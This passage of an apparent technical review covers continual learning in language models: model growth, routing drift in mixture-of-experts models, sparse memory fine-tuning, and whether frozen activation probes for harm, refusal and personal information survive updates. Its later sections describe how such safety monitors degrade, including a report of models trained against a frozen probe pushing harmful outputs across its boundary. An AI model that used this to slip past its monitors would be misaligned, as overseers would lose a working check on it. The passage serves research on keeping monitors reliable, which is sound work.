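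For mathematics, Adila and colleagues used a second version, G-Train, which trains both copies of W₁ and freezes both copies of ½W₂. It learned more than G-Freeze, but WinoGrande accuracy declined gradually as they enlarged more layers. The two copies of W₁ start out identical and receive identical gradients, so they should stay identical unless noise separates them. The doubled layer would then be equivalent to a layer of the original size whose first matrix had been fine-tuned in the ordinary way, so the mathematics result is weak evidence about growth.

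In G-Freeze, the frozen half of each MLP supplies only half of the original output and the trainable half supplies the rest, so part of the old function depends on weights that training may change. An engineer can still recover the base model exactly by deleting the trainable half and doubling the frozen output weights. Rounding should not affect this, because computers normally halve and double binary numbers exactly.

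### Function vectors

Adila and colleagues also examined the model's internals using function vectors, which are compact summaries of how a model performs a task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had used them to study forgetting in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*.

1. Give the model prompts that contain several worked examples of the task, and record each attention head's average activation at the end of the prompt.
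2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model tends to fail.
3. Replace one head's activation at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Take the ten heads with the largest effect and add up their averages from step 1.

Comparing the vectors before and after training shows whether the model still performs the task in a similar way. The table gives the results for Gemma3-1B.

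| New task | Method | Top ten heads shared with base model | Similarity to base model's function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Full fine-tuning | 2 | 0.28 |
| Entailment | G-Freeze | 5 | 0.95 |
| Translation | Full fine-tuning | 3 | 0.58 |
| Translation | G-Freeze | 5 | 0.76 |

Growth preserved the function vectors better in both cases, but not completely. Half of the ten most important heads changed even though G-Freeze freezes all the weights in the attention heads, because the altered MLPs had changed the activations that reached those heads.

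Jiang and colleagues argue that forgetting usually happens because a model activates the wrong function for an input, rather than because training has overwritten the right one. In one experiment, they trained a Llama 2 model on a series of tasks. Its score on counting objects fell to 67% of the original after two tasks, then rose to 122% after two more. This recovery would be surprising if training had erased the skill.

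### Thirty-six new directions

Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, studied whether added capacity survives later training. Lok trained a language model with 12 blocks and 253 million weights on Wikipedia text, then appended 36 more blocks, for a total of 857 million weights. The new blocks were copies of the old ones behind gates that started at zero. Other runs started the output weights at zero instead. Lok calls this method Net2Net, but the original Net2Net, by Chen and colleagues, duplicated units and inserted layers that copy their input.

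To measure capacity, Lok calculated how the model's outputs would change if each gate moved slightly. If none of these changes is a combination of the others, the 36 blocks provide 36 independent ways to alter the function. The number of independent ways was 36 when the gated blocks were added and still 36 after all later training. Disabling a quarter, a half or three quarters of the blocks lowered it to 27, 18 and 9, so the measure detects dead blocks. With output weights initialized to zero, the count started at zero and reached 36 during training.

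Lok also found that the new directions were independent of up to 1,024 directions sampled from the old weights. This is weaker evidence, because the sample is tiny compared with 253 million weights. Each test batch had only 256 token positions, so adjusting the final output matrix alone could probably produce almost any small change in the outputs, including the 36 new ones.

While the count stayed at 36, the model forgot a lot. The table shows the range of perplexities for the gated blocks over three training runs in each condition.

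| Training sequence | Weights trained after growth | Text tested | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, then books | New blocks only | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 92–93 |
| Wikipedia, then books, then code | New blocks only | Books | 28 | 437–481 |
| Wikipedia, then new text with replay | All | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 125–128 |

Lok froze all the original weights in the run where perplexity rose from 28 to 481, but the books had been learned by the new blocks, not by those weights. Training on code then overwrote the unprotected new blocks. This was ordinary forgetting in the new blocks, so it does not show that freezing failed. The rise from 25.9 to 92–93 is the fairer comparison with Adila and colleagues because it concerns text that the frozen weights had learned. The run with replay is not evidence about freezing because it changed the old weights too.

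### Room for new functions and retention of the old one

The number of live directions does not measure how much of its original function a network retains. Suppose the base model gives an old input a harm score of 2, and a new block with gate α changes the score to 2 − 3α. A small increase in α lowers the score by three times as much whether α is 0 or 0.5, so there is one live direction in both cases. But raising α from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score from 2 to 0.5, which is below a threshold of 1 for "harmful". Lok proves more generally that the count gives the number of ways the function can change from its current state, and that two networks with the same count can compute different functions.

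Adding room for new functions therefore does not ensure that a model keeps its old one. Lack of room was not why Lok's model forgot. After learning the code, the model still used the added capacity, but in new ways. The 36 directions were then nearly perpendicular to those used for the books, with a median angle of about 86 degrees. Developers who want retention have to train for it separately. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes one way to do this by training about a million added weights while penalising differences between the updated model's predictions and those of a frozen earlier version.

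As with adapters, switching off the new parts recovers the base model if its weights were frozen. In Lok's runs with frozen weights, setting the 36 gates back to zero would restore the original Wikipedia perplexity of 25.9. The ability to predict the books would still be lost unless someone had saved the new blocks before training on code.

### Why one grown model forgot more than the other

When Adila and colleagues froze the old weights, WinoGrande accuracy hardly changed, but when Lok froze them, perplexity more than tripled. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why the results differed, but other experiments test some of the possible explanations.

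Where new layers are added clearly can matter. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) added four copied layers with zero output weights to a 28-layer Qwen3 model, then trained it on medical text. The base model scored 62.6 on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. After training with the new layers spread evenly through the network, the score fell to 59.1, about the same as after full fine-tuning (59.4). It was 62.8 when the researchers instead copied the layers whose removal least damaged general text prediction, which were all near the end. Wu and colleagues found that eight blocks at the end of a LLaMA model preserved general accuracy about as well as eight spread through it. Both results are evidence against blaming Lok's decision to put the new blocks last, though neither study added as many as 36.

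In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the amount of new capacity made little difference. They added between 1 and 32 blocks to LLaMA2-7B and trained it on legal text. Its average score on five general tests was between 55.9 and 56.7 in every case, compared with 58.3 for the base model. The loss was larger on one of the five, MMLU, where the score fell from 46.9 to between 37 and 42. Lok quadrupled the number of blocks, a proportionally larger increase, but did not report how perplexity changed in the smaller versions.

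Long training does not necessarily cause forgetting. Wu and colleagues added eight blocks to LLaMA2-7B and trained them for 15,900 steps on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. Accuracy stayed at 74% on WinoGrande and rose by one point on MMLU. Lok trained for 9,000 steps on each kind of text. Neither Lok nor Adila and colleagues systematically compared different lengths of training, so we can only guess how training length affected their results.

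Adila and colleagues came closest to testing the construction. When they added zero-initialised layers to Gemma and froze the old weights, accuracy on the original task fell sharply as they added more layers. This result comes from the same model and the same kind of test as their main experiment, so a difference in how the two studies measured forgetting cannot explain it. But the comparison changed two things at once, since the new capacity was in separate layers and also started from zero. The result also conflicts with the stable WinoGrande score in LLaMA Pro, which used zero output weights. Adila and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain the conflict, but nobody has tested this.

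The kind of new data may matter too. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained Pythia-410M on mathematics, code or Korean. Perplexity on other text rose by about 4%, 8% and 93% respectively. Across the three, the rise was larger when tokens that were rare in the new data made up more of the old text. They traced much of the damage to the output weights for those rare tokens. Lok had frozen these weights. One conjecture is that the new blocks still made the same tokens less likely by changing the activations that reach the weights.

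Finally, perplexity can rise sharply without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, and after training these fall to 0.06 and 0.01. The right answer is still more probable, so accuracy is unchanged, but perplexity on that answer is ten times as high. In Lok's first run, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 3.6, which need not change many choices between two answers. Some failures don't show up in perplexity either. *TFGN* (2026) reports that models trained on Python started continuing English prose but switched to Python partway through, a collapse that average perplexity did not reveal.

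The difference in measures plausibly explains much of the gap, but this is untested because Lok did not report task accuracy and Adila and colleagues did not report perplexity. Measuring the enlarged Gemma model's perplexity on ordinary text would be an easy test.

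## Mixture of experts and sparse memories

In a grown network, every input passes through the added parts. A mixture of experts instead has several subnetworks, called experts, in the same layer, and runs only a few of them on each input. Many large language models now use this design because it adds capacity with little extra computation per token. It also seems well suited to conservative extension, since a developer could freeze the existing experts and add one for new material. However, adding an expert can change how the model processes old inputs, because a small component called the router chooses the experts for each input and could choose the new one for them.

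### How a new expert changes old outputs

In a transformer, the experts usually replace a block's MLP. The layer processes each token in three steps.

1. The router gives each expert i a score sᵢ, the dot product of the token's activations x with a list of numbers stored for that expert.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into routing weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
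3. The layer outputs the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x).

Suppose a layer has two experts and always uses both. On some old input, they score 1 and 0. A developer then adds a third expert, which also scores 1 on that input, and the layer uses all three.

| Expert | Score | Routing weight before | Routing weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 2 (old) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
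| 3 (new) | 1 | – | 0.42 |

After the new expert is added, the old experts' combined share of the routing weight falls from 1 to 0.58, although their stored weights and scores have not changed. If expert 1 outputs a harm score of 2 and expert 2 outputs 0, the layer's output before the addition is 1.46, above a threshold of 1 for "harmful". Afterwards, the old experts contribute only 0.84. A developer can add a new block without changing the function by starting it with an output of zero, but this would not help here, because the new expert takes its share of the routing weight whatever it outputs.

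Selecting only the top experts can prevent this problem or make it worse. If k is 2 and the new expert scores −1, the router doesn't select it, and the old routing weights stay at 0.73 and 0.27. If it scores 0.5, it replaces expert 2. The result also depends on whether softmax is applied before or after selection. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a standard layer that applies softmax to all the scores before selecting. In that case, a new expert with a score of −1 lowers the old routing weights to 0.67 and 0.24 without running, unless the layer rescales the selected weights to add up to 1.

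A model's behaviour on old inputs stays exactly the same if those inputs never reach new experts and the old experts' routing weights for them do not change. Everything else that processes old inputs must also be frozen, so that each layer's router receives the same activations as before.

Wang and colleagues enlarged a mixture of experts in another way that preserves the function at the start. They copied every expert along with its router scores and doubled k. Each original expert and its copy then split the original's routing weight, so the sum is the same, apart from the effect of slight added noise.

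### Adding experts for new data

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, use the term routing drift for changes in how a router treats old inputs. In an existing image classifier that adds experts as it learns, they found that the router sent images from the first task to experts added several tasks later.

The remedy is to record the average routing weights for each old class, assign zero to all later experts, and penalise the router for departing from this target. The old images are no longer available, so the method samples artificial router inputs that resemble them. If N is the number of old classes and the penalty is at most ξ, the total drift on these samples is at most √(2Nξ). With 50 classes and a penalty of 0.01, the average drift per class can be up to 0.02, on a scale where 2 means no overlap.

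This protection is approximate. Softmax never gives an expert a weight of exactly zero, although top-k selection can set a very small weight to zero. The target is also an average for the class, so a router that matched it perfectly would route unusual members of the class differently than before.

Both the routing and the experts can drift. *SAME* (2026) describes a model in which training on later tasks also changes the old experts. Even after researchers retrained the router on the first task, accuracy on that task fell as the model learned others, so the experts had lost some of their ability on it.

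*Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents Lifelong-MoE, which adds new experts as the training data changes and freezes the old experts and their part of the router. The researchers trained a language model on English web pages, then on text in other languages, and then on conversations, increasing the number of experts per layer from 16 to 28 to 32. The attention layers and other shared parts kept training, with a penalty for departing from the earlier model's outputs.

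The model still forgot a lot. Its score on English trivia questions fell from 33.7 to 26.8 after the second stage and to 20.2 after the third, a total loss of 40%. Its translation score fell by 15% during the third stage. Ordinary models without experts did worse. One with a penalty on weight changes lost 49% on trivia and 73% on translation, and one with replay lost 44% and 39%.

Freezing seems to have contributed little. In a smaller version without the output penalty, the final trivia score was 6.90 with nothing frozen, 6.39 with only the experts frozen, 6.82 with only the router frozen and 6.98 with both frozen. These differences are too small to support a conclusion without repeated runs. Freezing probably helped little because the shared layers kept changing, so the frozen experts received altered activations, as frozen layers downstream of an adapter do.

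*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), designed to let organisations contribute to a language model without handing over their data, also freezes the shared layers. Each contributor receives a public model with 7 billion weights and trains one new expert next to a frozen copy of the public expert. The contributor also trains the new expert's row of the router, which starts as an average of numerical summaries of the contributor's documents. The developers combine the experts simply by stacking these rows. A negative constant added to each new expert's score makes the router favour the public expert in doubtful cases.

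With seven new experts, the average score across a range of tests rose from 42.4 to 51.3, and the mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 52.1. But the score on five question-answering tests fell from 58.8 to 53.2, even though every weight of the public model was still there. A short round of training for the router alone raised it to 59.8, so poor routing explains this loss well.

FlexOlmo does not meet the condition for exact preservation. It runs four of its eight experts on every token, and only one of the eight is old, so at least three new experts process every old input, though their routing weights may be small. But experts are easy to remove. When Shi and colleagues removed the one trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. Removing all seven new experts would restore the public model exactly.

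Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) report in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that this strict freezing worked for learning from raw text but not for later training on instructions and rewards. They therefore let each expert's training change more of the shared layers at each stage, averaged the resulting versions, and then trained only the router. The table shows the scores as they added experts to a model already trained for conversation.

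| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| + mathematics expert | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| + code expert | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| + tool-use expert | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| + safety expert | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the experts do not interfere with each other, and the scores for mathematics and code support this. But chat, the initial model's main skill, was preserved less well than these. Its score fell by ten points even though the original expert stayed frozen.

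### Safety and the choice of experts

Routing matters for value specification because some safety behaviour depends on particular experts. Kim and colleagues report that in models trained to refuse harmful requests, those requests consistently activate certain experts, and that the models become much less safe without them. Fine-tuning, even on harmless data, changed how the router assigned harmful requests to experts, and the models became less safe as this drift grew.

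To counter this, Kim and colleagues penalised changes in the routing of harmful requests. They fine-tuned the OLMoE model on a summarisation task with some harmful examples mixed in. The model answered 62% of harmful requests unsafely without the penalty and 5% with it, while its summarisation performance was almost the same. The correlation between drift and harm would be weak evidence alone, but this result makes it likely that changes in routing caused much of the harm.

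Safety training can also work mainly through the router. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that ordinary safety training could raise a model's scores by sending requests to experts that were already safe, without correcting the unsafe ones. The improvement collapsed when they restored the original routing. A developer who checked only the model's answers would not have noticed that the unsafe experts were unchanged.

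Many recent models have shared experts, which process every token, as well as experts that the router selects. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons relevant to safety in four such models and found them in both kinds of expert. Their density in the shared experts was 63% to 89% of that in the selected ones. Training small low-rank updates on the shared experts alone made the models considerably more resistant to attempts to remove their safety behaviour.

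Freezing an expert that recognises harm preserves its weights, which is one of the four kinds of preservation. But if the router stops selecting that expert for some harmful request, the expert computes nothing for that request, so its activations and its role in the decision are lost.

### Updating a few rows of a memory

A sparse memory is a large table of trainable rows, and each input reads only a few of them. Training can therefore update only particular rows and leave the rest of the model frozen.

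Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a language model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory of a million rows replaced one middle layer's MLP. Each row has a key and a value, and is much like a tiny expert. For each token, the layer computes a query from the activations, finds the 32 keys that match it best, and adds up their values using softmax weights. It does this four times in parallel.

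Training every row that the new data read still caused severe forgetting, because some rows serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore chose rows with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words. A row's score is

(its share of all reads on the new data) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1)),

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that read the row. With B = 1,000, a row that accounts for 1% of the new reads but also appears in 999 ordinary batches scores about 0.00001. A row with only 0.1% of the new reads that appears in 9 ordinary batches scores 0.0046, about 460 times as much. At each step, training changed only the values of the 500 rows with the highest scores.

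The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and measured forgetting on a separate set of factual questions. The score on those questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well. They used a different optimiser for the memory than for the other methods, but the memory still led to less forgetting when all the methods used the same one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memories to models that were trained without them and also reports little forgetting.

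The protection depends on the sample of ordinary text. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with the trivia questions, forgetting increased significantly, because the formula no longer singled out the rows used for other abilities. To protect a goal concept, the sample would need to include text where that concept matters.

### Learning seven languages in three ways

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, compared a sparse memory with LoRA inside a much larger model and measured representation drift directly. The model was a version of Qwen3.8 with 48 layers, a mixture of experts with 125 billion weights, and a built-in memory of 320 million rows. The memory uses a fixed formula (a hash) instead of learned keys to turn each pair and each triple of consecutive tokens into row addresses, so every token reads 16 rows. The model reads the memory at its second layer.

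Wu taught the model to inflect words in Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic, in that order, with 5,000 examples each. The updates went to one of three places:

- Memory: only the table rows that the current language's examples read.
- Shared LoRA: one low-rank update that continued to train on each new language.
- Merged LoRA: a fresh low-rank update for each language, merged into the model's weights before the next.

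Drift here is the size of the change in the activations that reach the output layer, as a percentage of their original size. Wu measured drift on general inputs (128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems) relative to the base model. For each learned language, Wu measured drift relative to the model as it was when it finished learning that language.

| Measure after all seven languages | Base model | Memory | Merged LoRA | Shared LoRA |
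|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on general mathematics | – | 26% | 64% | 97% |
| Drift on general code | – | 15% | 35% | 39% |
| Mathematics problems solved, of 128 | 71 | 68 | 94 | 32 |
| Programming problems solved, of 64 | 51 | 55 | 55 | 52 |
| Average drift on learned languages | – | 39% | 30% | 38% |
| Average rise in loss on learned languages | – | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Final accuracy over the seven languages | – | 57% | 69% | 66% |

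The memory disturbed general inputs least. The large changes in mathematics scores with LoRA mostly follow the number of answers that the grading program could not parse, so they reflect mathematical skill less than they seem to.

Drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and then stayed between 21% and 26%. One reason is that the model reads few of the changed rows when it processes most general text. Training on all seven languages changed only 0.21% of the table. If the model reads none of those rows for an input, the activations for that input stay exactly the same at every layer, because everything else is frozen and the addresses depend only on the text.

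The other reason is that successive changes partly cancelled out. If a representation moves by one unit and then by another unit at right angles, its squared distance from the start is 2, the same as the sum of the two squared moves. If the second move reverses the first, the distance is zero. On mathematics, the memory's final squared drift was 15% of the sum of its squared moves, compared with 41% for merged LoRA and 56% for shared LoRA. The design doesn't guarantee this cancellation, and Wu tested only one order of languages and one random seed, so drift could still accumulate over a longer series.

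Drift on mathematics was uneven, which matters for protecting a particular concept. The median was 13%, but the most affected 5% of problems drifted by more than 58%. Wu also presented the general problems as plain text, while the language examples used the model's chat format. For general requests in chat format, the model would read the rows for that format, which every language changed, so these requests might drift more than the table suggests.

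Those shared rows largely explain why the stored languages interfered with each other. Each language shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier ones, including the rows for the chat format and instructions. Suppose the score for a correct Sami ending is the sum of a row specific to Sami and a shared row, both equal to 1. If training on Navajo changes the shared row to −1, the Sami score falls from 2 to 0, even though the Sami row has not changed. By the ninth layer, inputs from learned languages had drifted by 31%, compared with 4% for general inputs.

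The memory also learned the harder languages less well. Just after training on Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test words right, compared with 31 or 32 for LoRA. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the memory trained only about 16 million parameters per language, while a LoRA update trained 2.8 billion.

General drift predicted forgetting poorly. The memory had the least general drift but forgot the learned languages about as much as shared LoRA did. Drift on a language's own inputs predicted forgetting much better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss over 18 combinations of language and method. In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8B, which had no memory until Wu added an empty one, the correlation was 0.71. Some of this correlation may arise because languages learned earlier had more time both to drift and to be forgotten.

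There is a good mathematical reason to expect the connection. Wu kept the output layer frozen, so it acts as a fixed readout. Let u be the readout direction for the correct token, v the direction for a competitor, and e the drift on a given input. The correct token's lead over the competitor then changes by exactly

(u − v) · e.

If u − v is (1, 0) and the lead is 2, a drift of (0, 5) leaves the lead unchanged, while a smaller drift of (−3, 0) makes the competitor win. The formula includes only drift on that input, so measurements on mathematics problems cannot show whether a Navajo verb is safe from drift. Similarly, a designer checking whether a harm readout still works has to measure drift on the inputs it is meant to judge.

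Wu recommends writing new knowledge only to the memory and leaving the rest of the model fixed. That seems sensible for a goal concept that the base model already has. It gives less protection to a concept that the model learns later and stores in the memory, because further learning can overwrite the memory rows that the concept shares with other material.

### Recognising old inputs

In all these designs, preserving a goal concept depends on recognising which inputs are old. Progressive networks have a similar problem when choosing a column for a whole input, but a router makes this choice for every token in every layer.

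Suppose a developer freezes an expert that detects harm and adds one for chemistry. A request for a dangerous synthesis involves both the harm concept the model already has and the chemistry it is learning. If the chemistry training data contain no harmful requests, the router can learn to send everything with chemical vocabulary to the new expert without increasing its training loss. The harm expert would then not receive requests for dangerous syntheses, which are the ones the developer most needed it to detect.

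One precaution is to fall back on the old model in doubtful cases. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system that freezes a separate group of experts, with its own router, for each subject. The system identifies an input's subject with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and uses the original model for unfamiliar subjects. This protects the old behaviour on inputs unlike any of the new data. It would not help with the dangerous synthesis, because that looks like ordinary chemistry.

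Wu's memory selects rows by the exact wording of the input, so two phrasings of the same harmful request can use different rows, and an update may change the model's response to one and not the other. But the fixed addresses make updates easier to check. An engineer can list the rows that each test input uses and compare them with the rows that training changed, without running the model. The model is certain to respond as before to any input whose rows are all unchanged, so the engineer can concentrate on testing the rest.

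A shared expert processes every token, so it does not need recognition. In the models that Meng and colleagues studied, its output is added in full, so new experts do not reduce its share. But the new experts can still cancel its effect, as a new unit cancelled the harm detector's effect in the toy network.

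## Whether concept detectors survive an update

Designers often read a goal concept using a probe outside the network, which they fit once to the base model and then leave unchanged. They can easily test whether the probe still works after an update by running the updated model on labelled inputs and checking whether the probe still separates them.

### Rotations and shifts

A linear probe computes a score w·x + b from a list of activations x and classifies them as "harmful" if the score is above a threshold. A frozen probe keeps the weights w and constant b that researchers fitted to the base model.

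Researchers usually measure a probe's performance by its AUC (the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms). The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful input higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose that the scores of harmless inputs are normally distributed around 0 and those of harmful inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If d is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

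AUC = Φ(d/√2),

which is 0.92 for d = 2. Now suppose that an update rotates the direction from the harmless mean to the harmful mean by 30 degrees and changes nothing else. The probe measures only the part of the difference that lies along w, so d falls to 2 × cos 30°, or 2 × 0.87 = 1.73. The probe keeps 87% of the separation, and its AUC falls only to 0.89. Larger rotations cost much more. At 60 degrees the AUC is 0.76, and at 90 degrees the probe is guessing.

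A detector with a fixed threshold can fail after an update even if its AUC stays high, and a shift in its scores can be worse than a rotation. With a threshold of 1, the original probe catches 84% of harmful inputs, and after the 30-degree rotation it catches 77%. If an update instead lowers every score by 1.2, the AUC is still 0.92 because the order of the scores is unchanged, but the probe catches only 42%. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this failure in models trained against a frozen probe, where harmful outputs moved across the fixed boundary although the two classes stayed separable.

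### How often frozen probes fail

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan fitted them to the activations at the last token of the prompt, at six layers, and then applied twelve kinds of update to the models. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, and the other seven involved low-rank updates.

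Probe AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA, 54% after QLoRA (which trains a low-rank update on top of a quantised model), and about 2% after quantisation alone. Roughly one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70 after fine-tuning, compared with none after quantisation. Duan's explanation is that quantisation is meant to keep the model's function the same, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging a LoRA update into the weights made almost no difference.

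How well a detector survived an update depended heavily on the concept. The table combines all twelve updates, and its last column shows the change in the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Cases where AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | −7 points |
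| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | −12 points |
| Requests to refuse | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | −3 points |

For high-stakes situations, an apparently trivial fall in AUC came with a 12-point fall in detection. A detector that has to keep false alarms rare can therefore deteriorate badly while its AUC hardly moves. (The high-stakes examples were synthetic, so their exact figures may not carry over to real conversations.)

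Duan suggests that the privacy probe was fragile because it depends on small details of the text, which may occupy directions in which the activations vary little. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models to remove personal information, so they may have changed what the probe measures. But the refusal probe remained fairly stable even though some updates trained the models on refusal.

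Developers may not have to recheck every probe after every update. Duan trained a predictor of which probes would fail, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the update type and the base model's activations. Rechecking the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in probe performance than choosing cases by simpler methods.

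Tsatsos obtained a more reassuring result with heavier updates. Tsatsos took probes from four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model (fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning). Although the safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, as described earlier, the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests, such as how to kill a Python process, use the same alarming words as unsafe ones, such as how to kill a person.

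In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the rotation alone would predict. Some of the rotation was probably perpendicular to w, where it cannot affect the score. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC, so developers should check whether a probe still works by testing it directly instead of measuring angles.

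Although the old probes' AUC was stable, new probes trained on the successors scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher. The successors separated the two kinds of prompt better than the base models did, and the old probes missed some of that improvement. With only 450 prompts, Tsatsos also could not rule out a fall of 0.03 to 0.05 in two of the distilled models. On a larger set of prompts from another source, the worst plausible fall was less than 0.03.

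### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Duan's refusal probe also used XSTest, and it was the most stable of the four. Its AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 8% of all cases. Even if fine-tuning caused all of these falls, they would make up only 12% of the fine-tuning cases. The two studies therefore mostly agree on the task they share, and Duan's high overall failure rates come largely from the probes for personal information and harmful requests.

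However, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found larger losses on XSTest itself. They trained Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples. The AUC of ordinary frozen probes fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on the 3-billion-weight model and by 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7-billion-weight one. Probes lasted better on the distilled models that Tsatsos studied, even though those models had far more training, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference. Narrow training on refusals may disturb the relevant direction more than broad training, though Duan's refusal probe mostly withstood such narrow training.

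Layer choice probably explains part of the gap. Tsatsos chose the layer that best separated the training prompts, usually in the middle of the network or later, while Bakker and Louizos averaged over six fixed layers, starting with layer 4. A few bad layers lower an average but may hardly affect a median like the one Duan reported. Still, when Tsatsos tested a simpler readout at every layer, the largest fall was 0.03, so layer choice can't explain the whole gap.

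Token position may also matter. Tsatsos fed the prompts to the models as plain text and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. Duan used the chat format and read only the final token, just before the model begins its answer. Fine-tuning trains the model's answers, so it plausibly changes the activations there more. In a smaller comparison, Duan found that probes on the model's responses lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts, which fits this explanation. None of the three studies applied the same probe to both distilled and LoRA-tuned successors, so how much each factor contributes remains uncertain.

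### Moving the activations back

Filus and colleagues recovered missing features by mapping new activations back to old ones. This technique, called realignment, can often repair a frozen probe and needs no labels.

1. Run a set of prompts through both the base model and the updated model.
2. Fit a map A that turns each updated activation into something close to the base activation for the same prompt, for example by least squares.
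3. For a new input, compute the updated model's activations, apply A, and give the result to the old probe.

If the update rotated every activation by 30 degrees, A would rotate them back, and if the update added a constant to every activation, A would subtract it.

Duan tested this on 216 cases. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a lenient criterion, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. For personal information, AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the base model. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt with itself.

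This is good evidence that the distinction had moved and had not been erased. If A is linear, the realigned score is

w·(Ax) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + b,

which is just another linear probe on the updated activations. Realignment can therefore succeed only if the updated model still separates the two classes linearly. It finds the new direction without being told which inputs are harmful. Probes that Duan retrained with labels led to the same conclusion, recovering a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

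*λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) describes mapping an updated model's representations back to the old ones with an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation, which preserves all angles and distances. Such a mapping does not always fully restore concept detectors. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes in small models trained on synthetic stories fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, while a more general map, fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored the probes fully.

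Dingeto also produced a case that no realignment could repair. Training with an extra objective made 64 chosen words easy to detect from the activations of a model with 160 million weights, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 2,000 steps of training without that objective, the AUC fell to between 0.79 and 0.81, close to the 0.77 to 0.79 of a model that had never had the extra training. Dingeto fitted new probes at each stage, so outdated probes did not cause the drop. Applying the extra objective at every tenth step kept the AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. A goal concept trained into a model may likewise become harder to detect if later training does not include an objective that keeps it readable, although this result comes from a single run.

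Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less sensitive to drift. They replaced raw activations with relative representations, which describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors. If an update rotates the activations of the input and the anchors together, the angles stay the same. For instance, (1, 1) is at 45 degrees to the anchor (1, 0), and rotating both by 30 degrees does not change that.

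The best version joined the activations of six layers before computing the angles. After refusal training, its AUC on XSTest fell by 0.03 to 0.04 on the smaller Qwen model and by at most 0.012 on the larger one. It degraded much less than ordinary probes did.

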